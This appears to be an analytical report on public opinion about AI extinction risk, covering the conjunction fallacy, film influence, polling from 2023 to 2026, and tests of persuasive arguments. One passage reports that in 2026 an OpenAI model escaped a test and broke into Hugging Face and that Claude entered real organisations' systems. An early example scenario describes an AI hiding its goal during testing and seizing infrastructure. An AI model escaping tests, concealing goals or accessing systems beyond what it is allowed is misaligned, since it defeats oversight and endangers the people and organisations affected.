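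One explanation for why nuclear war felt more real than AI risk is that many people in 1983 remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has met a hostile superintelligence. This explanation relies on the self-reference effect. Rogers and colleagues showed in 1977 that people remember a word better after judging whether it describes them. That finding is about memory, so applying it to whether people believe a warning is something of a stretch.

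Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of theories such as terror management and the self-reference effect "inferential" and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that either operates with AI. They don't name exponential growth bias in that caveat, but their case for it also rests on studies of other subjects. They also suggest that much of the population may be constitutionally unable to engage with talk of extinction. But treating dismissal as a defence against fear doesn't account for people like Marcus, who has read the argument and says which steps he rejects.

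### One story and the general claim

Suppose someone describes an AI catastrophe in five steps. Companies race to build a superintelligence, it ends up with a goal nobody intended, it hides this goal during testing, it gains control of factories and power stations, and it kills everyone. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it probably won't come true even though each step is more likely than not.

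If a specific story about how AI kills everyone has a 17% probability, the general claim that AI will somehow kill everyone must be at least 17% likely, because it is true whenever the story is. If all the other ways it could happen add 8 percentage points, the general claim's probability is 25%.

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that covers it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination, and asked students to rank statements about her by probability. As Yudkowsky recounts, 89% ranked "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller", though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same error. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them for the chance that the United States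 and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and the typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break down, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The invasion made the breakdown feel more likely by giving it a cause, even though it added a condition.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students ranked possible police findings about a fictional businessman, Mr P, by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% thought it more likely than that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the statement said that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive has the most effect when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't obvious.

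By that standard, hatred is a poor motive to attribute to software, while commercial rivalry is a much better one to attribute to a company. An AI's drive to acquire resources falls somewhere between, since it explains a good deal once someone has argued for it. These judgments extrapolate from a crime story. To test them on AI, researchers would have to ask one group how likely it is that AI kills everyone by 2040, ask other groups the same question with one of these motives added, and compare the answers.

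People also make this error in bets, where they don't have to interpret the word "probable". Misreading the word therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some psychologists think people in these experiments take it to mean something looser, such as plausible. In one test, 125 students chose a sequence of dice rolls and won $25 if it came up. One sequence was the same as another with an extra roll added at the front, so the shorter one won whenever the longer one did. Even so, 65% bet on the longer one.

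However, the wording of the question makes a difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When the question was how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made that mistake. Using counts might also help people judge warnings about AI. For example, a forecaster could say that of 100 possible futures, 17 follow the five steps exactly and another 8 reach the same end in some other way.

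Counting futures also shows how far refuting the story should lower a listener's estimate. Suppose a critic proves that no AI could gain control of the factories in the way the story describes. That eliminates the 17 futures, but 8 of the remaining 83 still end in extinction, so a careful listener should drop from 25% to about 10%. But if the story was what made the danger feel real, the listener may drop to nearly nothing, because the general claim was never vivid on its own. A warning without a scenario lacks a mechanism, which was Ball's first complaint about Coxon, but adding a scenario gives critics five places to attack.

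The arithmetic doesn't show that the danger is real. If each step had a 30% chance, the story's probability would be about 0.2%, and knowing that the general claim is at least that likely would hardly matter. The other routes also need their own supporting reasons. If every route depends on the same doubtful step, refuting that step also refutes the general claim. Marcus's question about how machines would actually defeat people is an objection of this kind, because he asks it about any route, not only the one in the book.

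Yudkowsky describes a second error that has the opposite effect. People underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance of at least one. Extinction could come about in many ways, so he expects people to underestimate its probability. He notes that the same error can make people feel too safe. If safety depends on five independent safeguards all working, and each is 90% reliable, the chance that all five work is 59%. Confident, detailed arguments that nothing can go wrong therefore deserve as much suspicion as similar predictions of the end of the world.

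### Fictional evidence

Films are detailed stories that everybody already knows, and Yudkowsky thinks they do particular damage to arguments about AI. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to a page of that name on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he says that when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

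Yudkowsky complains that a novelist has to choose one path through the future and can never write "I don't know". He parodies an adventure story whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Storytellers also choose paths that make good stories. Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because a fight against robot soldiers is more fun to watch. Films therefore show malicious threats far more often than indifferent ones, regardless of which are more likely.

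Yudkowsky doesn't think audiences believe the films they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. "The movie is not believed, but it is available", he writes, and people cite it as if it had happened on some other planet. He admits to doing this himself. In an argument about whether implants would make people cleverer, somebody mentioned a character from a novel who had them and wasn't especially impressive. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was treating the novel as evidence.

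Yudkowsky argues that once a conversation about AI opens with *Terminator*, it turns to which side would win, and nobody asks what other kinds of machine people might build. Even someone who starts by refuting the film has accepted its terms. This is a reasonable objection to a common debating habit, but his essay relies on his memory of his own conversations, and he didn't measure how much the films changed anybody's opinion.

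### Absurdity as a guide

People sometimes reject an unfamiliar prediction because it sounds ridiculous. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky accepts that absurd claims are usually false, such as a claim that an object will fall upwards. But he argues that judging by absurdity misleads people when they ignore deeper knowledge, as someone would who refused to believe in helium balloons, and when surface appearances change quickly, as he thinks they do over fifty years of technological progress. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" claim that it would soon be possible to transmit the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concludes that over the past few centuries, people who called predictions absurd did worse than if they had said they didn't know.

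One reader commented that the examples were self-selected, because they included absurd-sounding things that happened and left out all those that didn't. The reader recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had turned out right or nearly right, and thought that a feeling of absurdity still had some value as evidence. Another commenter quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers but also at Bozo the Clown.

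A third comment comes closest to identifying the problem with the word "absurd." Suppose a critic calls ten predictions absurd, meaning that each has a 1% chance, and one of them comes true. Someone who gave each a 10% chance would have assigned about four times as much probability to that outcome. The critic was right about nine of the ten predictions but still did badly, because "absurd" implies near certainty. By this standard, no one should claim a "0% chance," as Huang did, while Marcus's objections to particular steps don't depend on how strange the conclusion sounds.

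Dismissing claims because they feel absurd can lead people to reject true ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who rejects evolution because he thinks monkeys obviously can't turn into people. But nobody has time to investigate every strange claim, so everyone sometimes relies on a feeling of absurdity.

### Whether films change opinion

The best-known experiment concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting *Terminator*. In a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, reported on the political science site Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young varied whether the questions used the "killer robots" label. They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen,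 half of them before the questions about weapons and half after. Neither the label nor being asked about films first had a significant effect on opposition to the weapons. An earlier survey by Carpenter had found equal support for a ban campaign under its plain name and its "killer robots" name.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially when the film questions came first. Films may shape opinion in people who watch enough of them, or people who already worry about machines may enjoy films about them. A survey taken at one moment can't rule out the second explanation. Asking about films is also a much weaker treatment than showing one, and a sample of 1,000 could miss a small effect.

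Pictures alone don't seem to do much either. Other researchers gave a nationally representative online sample a text about AI as social progress, a text about AI as a Pandora's box, both, or neither, along with pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film machines, or no picture. The text changed support for AI, but the pictures changed it only in combination with text. In another experiment, Markus Appel and colleagues showed people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, or a control film. The robot film left viewers with a clearer idea of what such robots are, and those with a clearer idea tended to see the robots as more closely connected to themselves. A film can therefore make a strange technology seem less alien, contrary to what critics of science fiction expect.

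There is little evidence that films have made the general public fear AI, and even less that they give people a reason to dismiss the danger. Vicsek and Pinter describe a "boomerang effect" in a few of their students, who thought the films so unfairly negative that they came to feel better about AI. They also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because these resemble film plots, but they inferred this from their interviews and didn't test it. Young and Carpenter's results count slightly against this suggestion. If resemblance to a film discredited a warning, the "killer robots" label should have reduced support for a ban, and it didn't. However, autonomous weapons are much closer to existing technology than superintelligence is, so a film label may do less to discredit warnings about them.

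The interviews are better evidence about where people get their ideas, and they suggest that a film could supply the students' only picture of the future even if they didn't believe it. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said that it hadn't influenced them. One said that *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often just by naming a film, while their good futures consisted of better hospitals and robots that do the washing-up.

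That may be changing. In the first round of interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and they talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some saw a fluent chatbot as a sign that the films had been partly right, while others thought using one made the films look silly.

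## What surveys show about doubters and about changing opinion

Vicsek and Pinter's interviews show how individual students think about AI, but 60 students in one city can't show how common each way of thinking is. Surveys can measure that. In a 2023 survey, researchers asked Americans who had just rejected the warning to explain why, and few mentioned science fiction.

### Reasons for disagreeing in 2023

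Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published in 2023. Hundreds of experts signed it, holding that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 342 of them disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments into themes, and another checked the sorting. A comment could count under more than one theme.

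| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of it (not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough) | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
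| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

Many people who put other priorities first objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Rethink Priorities warned against reading these comments as opposition to all action. Someone who refuses to rank AI with nuclear war may still want governments to do something about AI.

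Younger people gave this reason much more often than older ones (43.3% compared with 27.8%). The researchers divided the group at its median age of 30, so "older" here only means over 30. They were looking for any difference between groups, and they want a larger study to confirm this one.

The researchers noticed that many respondents who thought AI was not yet a threat treated its current weakness as reason enough to ignore the danger, without saying how soon AI might improve or how long precautions would take. One respondent couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed.

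### How many of these objections a new framing could answer

A warning that leaves out hostile or conscious machines, and explains that an AI could kill people without feeling anything, would answer some of the 17 people who said AI wasn't capable of causing extinction. One of them thought it had no reason to take over because it doesn't "experience actual emotion". The warning might also help with the ten who mentioned science fiction and the two who said AI has no body. If nobody gave two of these reasons, that makes 29 people, or 8.5% of those who disagreed. The real figure must be lower, because some of the 17 thought AI wasn't clever enough, and explaining its motives differently doesn't answer that objection.

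The misspecification framing could reach more people. About 30 said AI would stay under human control, and several reasoned that people program it. One wrote, "It will only do as programed." A misspecification warning starts from nearly the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, because what programmers ask for may differ from what they want. Adding this group brings the total to 59, or about 17%.

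The 80 people who said AI wouldn't cause extinction are harder to classify, because many gave no reason. Some may have pictured a robot army and found it silly. If all 80 did, and a better description would have satisfied every one, the total would reach about 41%. Even on that very generous assumption, most doubters gave reasons unrelated to the kind of machine described in the warning.

Ten people is a small number to draw conclusions from. Among similar recruits, chance alone could put the share who mention science fiction anywhere from about 2% to 5%. The researchers also didn't weight their sample to match the population. A bigger problem is that people may not know why they disagree. Rethink Priorities cautioned that the comments could be rationalisations, reasons people find afterwards for a view they hold on other grounds. Someone who thinks of *Terminator* and finds the subject embarrassing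 might write about climate change instead, because it sounds like a better reason. The influence of films could therefore be larger than 2.9% suggests. People may also have several objections, so answering the one they wrote down might not change their minds.

### The same objections in later polls

A YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American citizens, run from 31 March to 2 April, is relevant to the "not yet" objection. Respondents compared AI with professionals at 22 tasks, both now and in ten years. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better and 37% expected it to be better in a decade. The figures were 26% and 28% for scientific research, and 47% and 45% for translation, a difference small enough to be chance. The increase was larger for medical diagnosis, from 22% to 31%, and for driving, from 14% to 22%.

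Judging by these answers, much of the public expects AI in 2036 to be only a little better than AI in 2026. Someone who expects this can dismiss all four framings without considering the machine's motives. But on most tasks, roughly a fifth of respondents weren't sure, and their forecasts may be easier to change.

Many people also still saw dangers other than AI as likely causes of human extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

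### How the question changes the answer

In September 2026, a few days after the Coxon resignation, the London pollster Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline overstates these results, since a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

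Three months earlier, The Argument, an online magazine, had polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The share worried in the later poll was more than double that, but opinion needn't have changed over the summer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, as Hubinger does, could truthfully call the risk moderate in the later poll and extinction unlikely in the earlier one.

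Pollsters also ask how concerned people are, and concern mixes how likely a disaster seems with how bad it would be. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum post about an earlier YouGov survey, thought the wording of such questions probably biased the results. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that "a technology", with no mention of AI, would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned while 45% were not. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The gap may come partly from the months between the surveys and partly from naming AI, but "could potentially threaten" is also a weaker claim than "will end".

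| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | February to March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May to 3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |
| Public First, reported by The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% said moderate or greater |
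| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Questions about policy vary just as much. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners who cite the 48% as support for halting AI are probably counting many people who would choose a slowdown if offered one.

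### What worried people have in mind

Most Americans in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so fear of an out-of-control machine is not a fringe belief. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. One of the doubters in the 2023 study also expected more danger from governments turning AI on their own citizens than from a rogue system. None of the four framings is about deliberate misuse by people.

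Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked people to explain in their own words why AI was unsafe, as part of polling of more than 10,000 Americans. The main reasons were that AI gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is subject to too little control and regulation. Hostile machines were not among the main reasons. The complaint about weak control resembles the competition framing, which also leads to a demand for rules that bind every company.

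Most Americans also expect AI to cause accidental harm. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful outcomes that nobody intended, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. Most people therefore already accept a premise of misspecification warnings, that AI can go wrong by accident. People who give these warnings still have to explain how an accident could become a catastrophe, because respondents who agreed may have been thinking of nothing worse than a wrong diagnosis.

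### Which opinions have moved

Trends are most safely measured by repeating a question in the same words, as Quinnipiac has done in asking whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac called little changed. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also shows that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

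Trust in business has changed less. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The drop ended two years of gradual improvement, though trust was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

A national average can also stay the same while opinion within groups shifts in opposite directions. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), confidence that AI would act in the public interest was 46% both in late 2024 and in August 2026. Over that time it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

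Concern about extinction has also risen, but only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had lived through the same improvements in AI. The likeliest explanation for the difference is politics, since the Trump administration spent much of 2025 and 2026 promoting AI and mocking people who feared it. Neither survey tested that explanation, and liberals may have followed the news about AI more closely.

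The parties still agree on more than these trends suggest. Public First found that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. They are more divided over how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

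British polls also show a wary public. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid it and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing after a week of warnings. The King's question was about fear of AI in general, which covers everything from unemployment to extinction, so the 41% figure doesn't show how many Britons accept the catastrophic warning.

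### High risk, low priority

If 63% of a country saw at least a moderate risk that a foreign army would kill everyone, the army would probably dominate its elections, but AI did not dominate the American elections of November 2026. Jain's poll gives the clearest evidence on this gap between belief and priority because it measured both in the same people. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, though 27% thought extinction likely. The voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of the total.

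More than nine in ten of those who expected AI to wipe out humanity therefore considered at least two other issues more important. Only about 2% of all voters expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. The other 4% or so who named AI must have had something else in mind, such as jobs. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, though, because the poll counts a voter who ranks AI third the same as one who never thinks about it.

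Polls closer to the election gave similar results. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported the Pew Research Center's October survey, and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. On election day, *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Some of the voters who named the economy may have been worried about AI. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% of people expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, and a voter afraid of losing work to AI could reasonably answer "the economy".

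The gap could have several explanations. Some respondents may not mean what they tell pollsters about extinction, since ticking "almost certain" is a quick way to express dislike of AI. Others may believe the danger is real but think their vote can't reduce it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an article on an October poll by the same two organisations, reported that Americans had little confidence in either party on AI. A person who fears extinction but trusts neither party to prevent it has good reason to vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. More vivid warnings would do little to change that person's vote, but a candidate with a believable plan might.

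The gap isn't unique to AI. The forum discussion of YouGov's earlier poll included a comparison with a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, although European green parties had seen no great surge in support.

Support for AI rules is high even though people give the issue low priority. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These answers show that a politician who proposed such rules would meet little resistance from voters, but not that one who ignored the subject would lose votes.

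Voters did take sides on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community, and a separate poll that EconoTimes cited put the opposition at 72%. Research on psychological distance would predict roughly this, since data centres are nearby and visible. People can object to noise or electricity bills while thinking that talk of extinction is nonsense, so this opposition should not be counted as fear of superintelligence. Josh Marshall made a similar point in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), calling the two "distinct channels of opposition".

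### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

In the summer of 2026, people who warn about AI got the real examples they had long lacked. An OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Campaigners might expect these cases to make the warnings easier to believe. Before most of this news broke, Jain and his colleagues at The Argument had argued that the danger stays theoretical as long as people don't see AI's effects in their own lives, but that opinion can move quickly once it becomes real. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls gave little idea of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

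The September polls are mixed evidence for this. YouGov described concern as rising quickly in the United States and growing in Britain, and Quinnipiac's 73% came after weeks of stories about rogue agents. But the one measure that Quinnipiac included in both March and September, on harm in daily life, hardly moved. It had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before any of that summer's news. Both results could be right, because a break-in at a software company may make extinction seem more plausible to people without changing what they expect from AI at work or at school.

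Even a clear rise in September wouldn't show that the incidents caused it, because too much happened at once. Coxon resigned on 8 September. Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Public First began its interviews on 13 September. Its respondents could have been reacting to the break-ins, the resignation, the agreement between rival executives, or the amount of coverage. Who gives the warnings matters as much as the events. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. None of the themes reported in the 2023 study concerned such distrust, but its participants had to think of reasons themselves, while the 2026 respondents were asked about it.

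Pollsters could separate some of these causes. The simplest method is to ask the same questions shortly before and after an event, ideally of the same people. A survey already running on 8 September would be better, because researchers could compare people who answered on the 7th with people who answered on the 9th, as long as the two groups were otherwise alike. Comparing people who had heard of the break-ins with people who hadn't is easier but less informative, since those who follow AI news may have worried more to begin with. None of these methods would fully separate the effect of an incident from the effect of how journalists and campaigners described it. To do that, researchers have to give an account of the incident to some people, chosen at random, and withhold it from others.

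The elections are a weaker test of Jain's prediction about priorities. AI did not reach the top of voters' concerns in November, even after the incidents and the September warnings. It may still have risen from 6% in early June, but only asking the same question again could show whether it did.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has run surveys that come close to the right design. It put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 American adults in February and March and to a similar number in June and July. Respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, rather than the self-selected volunteers used in many online polls. Both rounds ended before Coxon resigned, so they could serve as a baseline if the centre asked the questions again.

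## Experiments that compare arguments for AI risk

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to read different warnings about AI risk and compared the results. The widest comparison is an informal poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best in that poll.

### Eleven arguments and four framings

AI Impacts surveyed around 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away much of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh, a control, had the same opening line about AI threatening humanity, followed only by the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The control shows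 how much answers change when people have read nothing relevant.

The researchers had written the real arguments for AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which presents most of them as numbered steps. They sorted the arguments by line of reasoning, so the arguments only partly match the four framings.

| Argument | What it says | Nearest framing | Effect on p(doom) |
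|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | People given far more power would choose futures that others find terrible | None | Top group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | None | Top group |
| Speed | Events move too fast for people to steer them | None | Top group |
| Second species | AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals | Indifference | Middle |
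| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AIs pursue goals that nobody managed to match to human welfare | Misspecification and indifference | Middle |
| Inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | None | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they have effects nobody wanted | Misspecification | Near the bottom |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition leads to results that no competitor wants, and AI intensifies it | Competition | Near the bottom |
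| Large impacts | Anything that changes the world this much could go badly wrong | None | Near the bottom |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute a lot to music | None | Third from bottom |
| Expert opinion | Experts see a real chance of catastrophe | None | Last |

None of the ten arguments is about malicious AI. "Competent non-aligned agents" comes closest. A working draft by AI Impacts called it "competent malign agents", and the finished version opens with computer games, where the machine's goals are the opposite of the player's. But its steps don't mention hatred, and its AIs have goals that conflict with human welfare because people failed to give them better ones. The poll results therefore can't be used to tell whether arguments about malice are less persuasive than the others.

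The three best arguments all fall outside the four framings, and none depends on an AI having goals of its own. For catastrophic tools, AI Impacts gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. AI could produce many such ideas in quick succession. For human non-alignment, the example is a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree on most present-day policies but would remake the world in very different ways if they could. People who find these arguments persuasive may be more used to worrying about harm from other people. That would fit Quinnipiac's September poll, in which more respondents worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone.

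The competition argument did badly, but AI Impacts tested a very abstract version of it. That version refers to selection pressure and to situations in which the best strategy for each side is risky for everyone, and its conclusion is that AI will make such competition more intense. It doesn't mention companies, skipped safety tests or a deadline, and it stops before anything terrible happens. Readers could agree with all of it and see no reason to raise their estimate of the risk of extinction. The result is therefore weak evidence against the framing that Coxon and many campaigners rely on, or against a warning that names two firms and describes what each is leaving out.

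Similarly, the black-box argument covers only the part of misspecification where engineers don't understand what they have made. It leaves out the gap between an instruction and what the person giving it wanted.

### How much the ranking can bear

Dividing 500 people among 11 arguments leaves about 45 for each. Overall, 20% of people raised their p(doom) after reading, so a typical argument moved about nine people upward. For two arguments with rates near 20%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

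1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 45) ≈ 0.165,

or about 17 percentage points. If one argument moved nine people up and another moved 15, the gap would be 13 points, which chance could easily produce. The eleven arguments also make 55 pairs. Even if all of them worked equally well, two or three of those pairs would probably look reliably different at the usual 5% threshold.

Combining arguments makes differences slightly easier to detect. The three arguments about human processes had roughly 136 readers in total, as did the three about new agents, so the margin of error for comparing the two groups is about 10 points. However, the researchers seem to have described these groups after seeing which arguments did well, and a pattern found that way needs to be confirmed in a new sample. The ranking is a reasonable source of ideas for a larger study, but not a reason to rewrite a campaign.

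It is uncertain whether the arguments, taken together, raised people's estimates. 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. In a sample of 500, that is about 100 people against 75. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in 15. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3%, from a starting average of 24%.

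The music control ranked third from bottom for raising p(doom), close to last, where a control should be. Yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, all of which averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Some may have rated the claim about music, which is easy to believe, and ignored the claim about a threat to humanity. Others may not have thought about it much. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. A high rating for "compelling" doesn't show that an argument changed anyone's beliefs, which matters for any message test that asks people which statement they find most convincing.

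The way people entered their answers also changed the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. People who used buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, one of the researchers, suggested that buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If the answer format can shift p(doom) this much, a rise of about 1% after reading a paragraph is hard to interpret.

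### Why expert opinion did worst

People who warn about AI often cite experts, as the 2023 extinction statement did with its signatures. In the AI Impacts poll, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments tested.

The most likely explanation is that the experts' estimates were lower than the participants' own. The argument said that typical members of expert groups often put a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction or something similar. Another version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, gives the figure as 0.4% to 5%. But the median participant had already answered 11%, and the average was 24%, so a typical participant who was persuaded by the experts would have lowered their estimate. A commenter on the AI Impacts post pointed this out, adding that people may give pollsters higher figures than they believe. The same argument might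 raise the estimates of an audience that starts at 1%. Hubinger's figure of 10% or more would also have moved estimates in a different direction.

The choice of experts may also matter. In July and August 2026 a research firm played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the script fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. This is partly a test of whether people trust technology executives, and an appeal to independent scientists might have done better.

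### Counterarguments

In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling, which puzzled the researchers until they noticed that they had printed counterarguments below it. They removed the counterarguments for the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall.

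Only 40 people took part in that comparison, but the split is uneven enough to take seriously. If each of the 28 who changed their minds had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. A bigger weakness is that the polls with and without counterarguments were separate rounds, so something else that changed between them could have caused the difference.

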